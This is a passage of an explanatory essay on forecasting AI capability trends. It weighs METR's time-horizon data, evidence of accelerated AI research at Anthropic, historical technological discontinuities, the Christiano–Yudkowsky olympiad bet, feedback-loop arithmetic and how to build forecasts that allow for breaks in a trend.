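Naam mainly argues that none of these tests is a good guide to real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff, he estimates that systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from test scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

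METR would expect much of the gap in level, because its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and because it compares AI systems with people who are new to the project and take longer than experienced staff. The slower growth is a more serious problem for anyone who extends METR's trend line to real work. But staff choose which tasks to give AI, and if they give it harder ones as it improves, its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat while its ability rises.

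### A step, a steeper line or noise

The strongest evidence of a recent break comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement, which is that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

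Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". But METR published a graph of the scores, and readers disagreed about its shape.

A one-time jump in scores and a lasting increase in the rate of progress look alike at first. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) comments on the graph and gives the recent rate as about 29 points a year, which makes the earlier rate about 15. After three months at the new rate, scores would be 3.5 points above the old trend, just as they would be after a single 3.5-point jump followed by progress at the old rate. After a year, the faster rate would put scores 14 points above the old trend, while the single jump would still leave them 3.5 points above it.

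In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Zvi accepts that Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they are further above the old trend line. dprkay fits a jump at Mythos together with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which also matches the points well. Both readings include a real change of rate, but the change is smaller in dprkay's. He also allows that the whole pattern might be noise that happens to match what people expected.

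The lower end of the confidence interval is 1.5, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the apparent acceleration. But the interval depends on two straight lines being the right description of the data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

One company can also speed up without the whole field doing so. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which would explain why Epoch's index of the best models stayed steady. Conversely, a total can speed up when no company does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing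 3- to 4-fold a year all along, and Anthropic 10-fold. If one company starts with 90 per cent of revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with 10 per cent and grows 10-fold, the total grows about 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster company's share of revenue rises each year.

Another possibility is that nothing has broken and forecasters have fitted the wrong curve. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models up to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. It rejected a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because it saw no sign of slowing. But a logistic curve is hard to recognise from its early part. If *K* is the ceiling and *y* the present level, then

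$$\frac{\text{logistic curve}}{\text{exponential with the same start}}=1-\frac{y}{K}.$$

If the ceiling is ten times the present level, the curve is only 10 per cent below the exponential. If the ceiling is twice the present level, the curve is 50 per cent below. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a single measurement could not reveal even a shortfall of that size, although a series might. METR's data therefore give no reason to predict a ceiling soon, but they can't exclude one.

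### How often past technologies jumped

When past data on a trend can't show whether it will break, forecasters can look at how often other trends have broken. The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and reported on 37 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). It counted a jump as a discontinuity if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate.

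AI Impacts found ten events that had each clearly advanced at least one trend by more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to hours, and the atomic bomb in 1945, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. They also include the discovery in 1987 of a material that loses all electrical resistance at a much higher temperature than any known before. AI Impacts listed another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

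Discontinuities are therefore not extremely rare, but the proportion of ten in 37 is not the chance that an AI trend will jump. The group examined many of the trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so the proportion is probably too high for trends in general. The trends also covered periods ranging from decades to thousands of years.

A less obvious problem with applying the study to AI is that the size of a ten-year jump depends on how fast the trend is. If the time horizon doubles every 196.5 days, ten years of progress is 18.6 doublings, or a 400,000-fold increase. That would take the horizon from 320 minutes to about a thousand years of full-time work. A new model that raised the horizon fivefold overnight would be only 15 months ahead of the trend, so AI Impacts would not count it. The study is good evidence that very large jumps are uncommon, but companies and governments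 would struggle with much smaller ones.

### Two forecasts of a mathematics medal

In late 2021 the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in writing whether AI progress would be gradual. Christiano argued that before anyone builds a system that does something very well, somebody will usually have built one that does it slightly worse. When a task is valuable, many companies compete to do it better, so few large gains are left for anyone to find all at once. Yudkowsky replied that people had not been able to predict from smooth curves what systems would be able to do. He also pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's, yet humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting for technology, whereas AI companies try to improve the abilities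 that matter to them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school pupils. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach the gold medal standard by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its system had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold.

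The gold medal result slightly favours Yudkowsky. He had given it a probability of about 16% and Christiano about 8%, so the likelihood ratio is about 2. Someone who thought the two equally good guides beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no system had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

The result is also better evidence about the speed of progress than about its smoothness. Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but AI had already come close to gold a year earlier. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points then, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems.

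Gradual progress can be very fast. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" that AI causes a disaster within six months. Such short timelines remain unusual even among people who worry about AI, according to the article. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's perplexity graph by saying that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on it. He was right that such a curve does not forecast particular abilities.

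### Feedback and limits

Good forecasts of a break depend on knowing what could cause one. The main candidate for a faster trend is AI that helps build better AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a better model does more of the coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and does still more. METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent speed-up comes from this loop. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw more of the evidence, but nobody else can judge how strongly it supports the 80 per cent figure.

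Small changes in the strength of the loop make a large difference later. Suppose the time horizon now doubles in four months, and each further doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the same time, or 10 per cent more.

| Each doubling takes | Two doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 7.6 months | 26 months |
| the same time | 8 months | 40 months |
| 10% more time | 8.4 months | 64 months |

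After two doublings, the three cases differ by less than a month, which no current test could detect. After ten, when the horizon has grown a thousandfold, they differ by more than three years. If each doubling kept taking 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, and the formula would give an infinite horizon. The trend would therefore have to depart from the formula before then.

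The feedback is weaker if AI speeds up only part of the work. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, but even if they were right, the company need not have gone 12 times as fast. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

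$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/12}.$$

With *f* at 55 per cent, the speed-up is about 2, close to METR's estimate. Making the AI infinitely fast would raise it only to 2.2, because people would still do the other 45 per cent at the old speed. But if *f* rose to 90 per cent and the AI's speed stayed the same, the speed-up would be 5.7. Forecasters should therefore judge the strength of the loop by how much of the research AI can do as well as how fast it does it. METR received poor designs when it asked models to invent tests, which suggests that some of this work still needs people.

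Limits on money, computing power and electricity could slow the trend. A one-gigawatt data centre already uses as much electricity as a city. If developers doubled that every year, after ten years they would need about 1,000 gigawatts, more than twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. dprkay points to researchers' use of AI as another input that can't grow for long. By August 2026, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most were each using about $7,500 worth a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, which it had revised several times during its investigation.

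Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose, perhaps because they believe a forecast of rapid progress. Astronomers did not have this difficulty with Mercury, because their predictions did not affect its orbit.

People who know these mechanisms well still misjudge when they will take effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but there was no very large jump. For 2026, according to Zvi, he expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, so his forecast was probably too low.

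### Making a forecast that allows for breaks

Forecasters can improve on a single trend line by writing down several models, each with a mechanism that would make it true, and giving each a probability. For example, someone might give a 50 per cent chance that the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, 25 per cent that AI research by AI cuts the doubling time to two months, and 25 per cent that limits on computing lengthen it to eight. After a year the horizon would have grown 8-fold, 64-fold or 2.8-fold. The probability-weighted average is about 21-fold, but reporting only that figure would hide that 8-fold growth is the most likely result and that there is a 25 per cent chance of less than 3-fold.

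These percentages are judgements, as the priors were in the calculations about tides and sunrises. Stating them lets other people object to a particular number and the forecaster revise them when results arrive. The three models predict that the horizon will grow 2-fold, 4-fold or 1.4-fold over four months. Suppose METR measures a 3.5-fold rise, and its measurements are typically off by a factor of 1.5. By Bayes's method, the chance that the fast model is right rises from 25 per cent to about 53 per cent, and the chance that the slow one is right falls to about 5 per cent.

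One good result could also reflect a one-time jump, so the forecaster should not stop there. If the rate has changed, the next four months should bring another fourfold rise, whereas after a one-time jump they should bring only a doubling. It is also sensible to reserve some probability for models nobody has written down, because a model's margin of error leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong, as it does in estimates of collider safety.

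Forecasters should choose in advance which results would change their minds. Otherwise they can explain any result afterwards. For each result, they should specify the test, the size of the change, the date, and how many models from how many companies must show it. The test must also be hard enough to measure the change. "A horizon above 40 hours by November 2026" would have been a poor choice if measured with METR's old tasks, because those tasks could not distinguish 40 hours from 20.

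Anthropic had set itself such a sign. It promised stronger precautions once its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one, and in August 2026 it said it had not reached that point. In November, METR estimated that the rate of progress had increased about twofold. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone had raised the rate about 1.8-fold, just below the threshold. If the threshold refers to the total increase, Anthropic had roughly reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thought the company had already crossed it. When the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3, a twofold threshold cannot settle the dispute unless Anthropic also says whether to use the best estimate, the lower end or the upper end.

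In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi advises having a plan that works whether or not AI improves very fast in 2027. Preparing too early may do less harm than preparing too late. A government that prepares a year too early wastes some money, while one that waits for proof may have no time left to prepare. This difference can justify preparing for a break in the trend that is less likely than not, but it does not make the break more likely.
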